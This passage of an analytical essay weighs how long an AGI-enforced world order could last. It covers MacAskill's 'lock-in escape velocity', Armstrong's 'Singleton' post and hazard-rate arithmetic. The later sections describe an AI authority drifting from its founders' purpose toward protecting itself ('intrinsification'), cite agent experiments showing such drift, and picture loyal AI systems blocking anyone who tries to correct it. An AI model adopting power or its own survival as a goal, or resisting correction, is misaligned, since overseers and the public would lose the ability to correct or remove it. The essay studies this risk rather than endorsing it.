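These simulations are far too short to test reliability over centuries. Each model went through ten runs of 30 quarters, or 75 simulated years in all. Even with no failures, 75 years would rule out only hazards above about 4% a year, which is 40,000 times the hazard that a million-year life requires. Showing that a hazard is as low as 0.0001% a year would take about three million years without a failure. Running a million copies for three years would be equivalent only if the copies failed independently and no problem took longer than three years to build up.

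### How long could such an order last?

MacAskill thinks a dominant power could enforce a constitution indefinitely by training an AGI to understand and uphold it, giving the AGI control of the army and police, and storing copies of the AGI in several places. If anyone doubted that the systems in charge were still faithful, they could reload the original. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what the American constitution means. He also expects any worldwide institution to last longer because it has no outside competition pressing it to change.

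He adds that a government need not have all this technology at the start. If it can secure its power for ten years, it may use them to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose that each period is twice as long as the last and carries a 5% risk of failure. The hazard starts at about 0.5% a year, as in the running example, and halves with each period. The government then has about a 71% chance of lasting a thousand years and a 43% chance of lasting a million. With a constant hazard, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be 0.7%.

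The chance of lasting a million years depends on the hazard continuing to halve. If improvements ran out after the fifth period, the hazard would stay at about 0.03% a year, and that chance would be practically zero. For past states, the hazard rose during their first two centuries. MacAskill responds that their leaders died, could not choose their successors' values and could not foresee new technology, and that AGI could change all of this. He is not confident that any particular route to permanence will open, but he expects the uncertainty about how good the future will be, measured as variance, to shrink by about a third this century.

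Stuart Armstrong weighed the risks and benefits of a world government in *Singleton*, an early post on the forum LessWrong. He expected such a government to reduce the risk of nuclear war, handle pandemics with one strategy and make it possible to regulate dangerous technology. The danger he saw was a stable tyranny with mass surveillance, which he assumed no popular revolution could overthrow. But from an informal reading of history, he judged that dictatorships are not very stable, that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent change, and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders.

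Armstrong suggested studying isolated societies, such as Tokugawa Japan, and remote villages where everyone watches everyone else. He admitted that none fits well, and asked whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without the example of revolutionary France. One commenter objected that a world government would just relabel wars between states as conflicts between interest groups. Another replied that warring parties are generally less dangerous than warring states.

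His evidence gives some hope about a tyranny run by people, because several of the regimes he had in mind, including the Soviet Union and China, improved after a leader died. It gives much less hope about one run by AI. MacAskill imagines a Stalin who had uploaded his mind, or trained a close imitation of it, and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies, in which case no successor could have softened the regime.

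### Keeping power but losing the purpose

An AI authority could also fail while remaining secure. Its founders might set it up to protect democracy, and ten centuries later it might protect only itself. A historian using any of the three definitions of state death would still count it as alive, so historical failure rates don't include this kind of failure.

An AI system might drift from its purpose through "intrinsification", a term Arike and colleagues cite for adopting a means, such as making money or gaining power, as a permanent goal. They looked for early signs by telling agents to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to their real one. The longer the temporary phase lasted, the further the agents drifted afterwards. In later tests by Menon and colleagues, most models recognised that the temporary phase was over and invested their new money correctly, but several failed to sell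 what they had bought earlier. A world authority's temporary phase would never end, because it would have to treat its own survival as a means for as long as it existed.

Suppose that an AI-run world authority has a 0.0001% chance of breaking up each year and a 0.1% chance of losing its purpose. After a thousand years it would almost certainly still be in power, but it would have only a 37% chance of still doing what its founders wanted. On average it would serve its purpose for about a thousand years, then rule for nearly a million more after losing that purpose.

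People have often removed governments that no longer served them, by voting, by revolt or with help from abroad. An AI authority might hold elections and obey the results, which Finnveden and colleagues consider compatible with preventing revolutions. But if its respect for elections eroded, the loyal systems that protected it from coups would also protect it from anyone trying to correct it.
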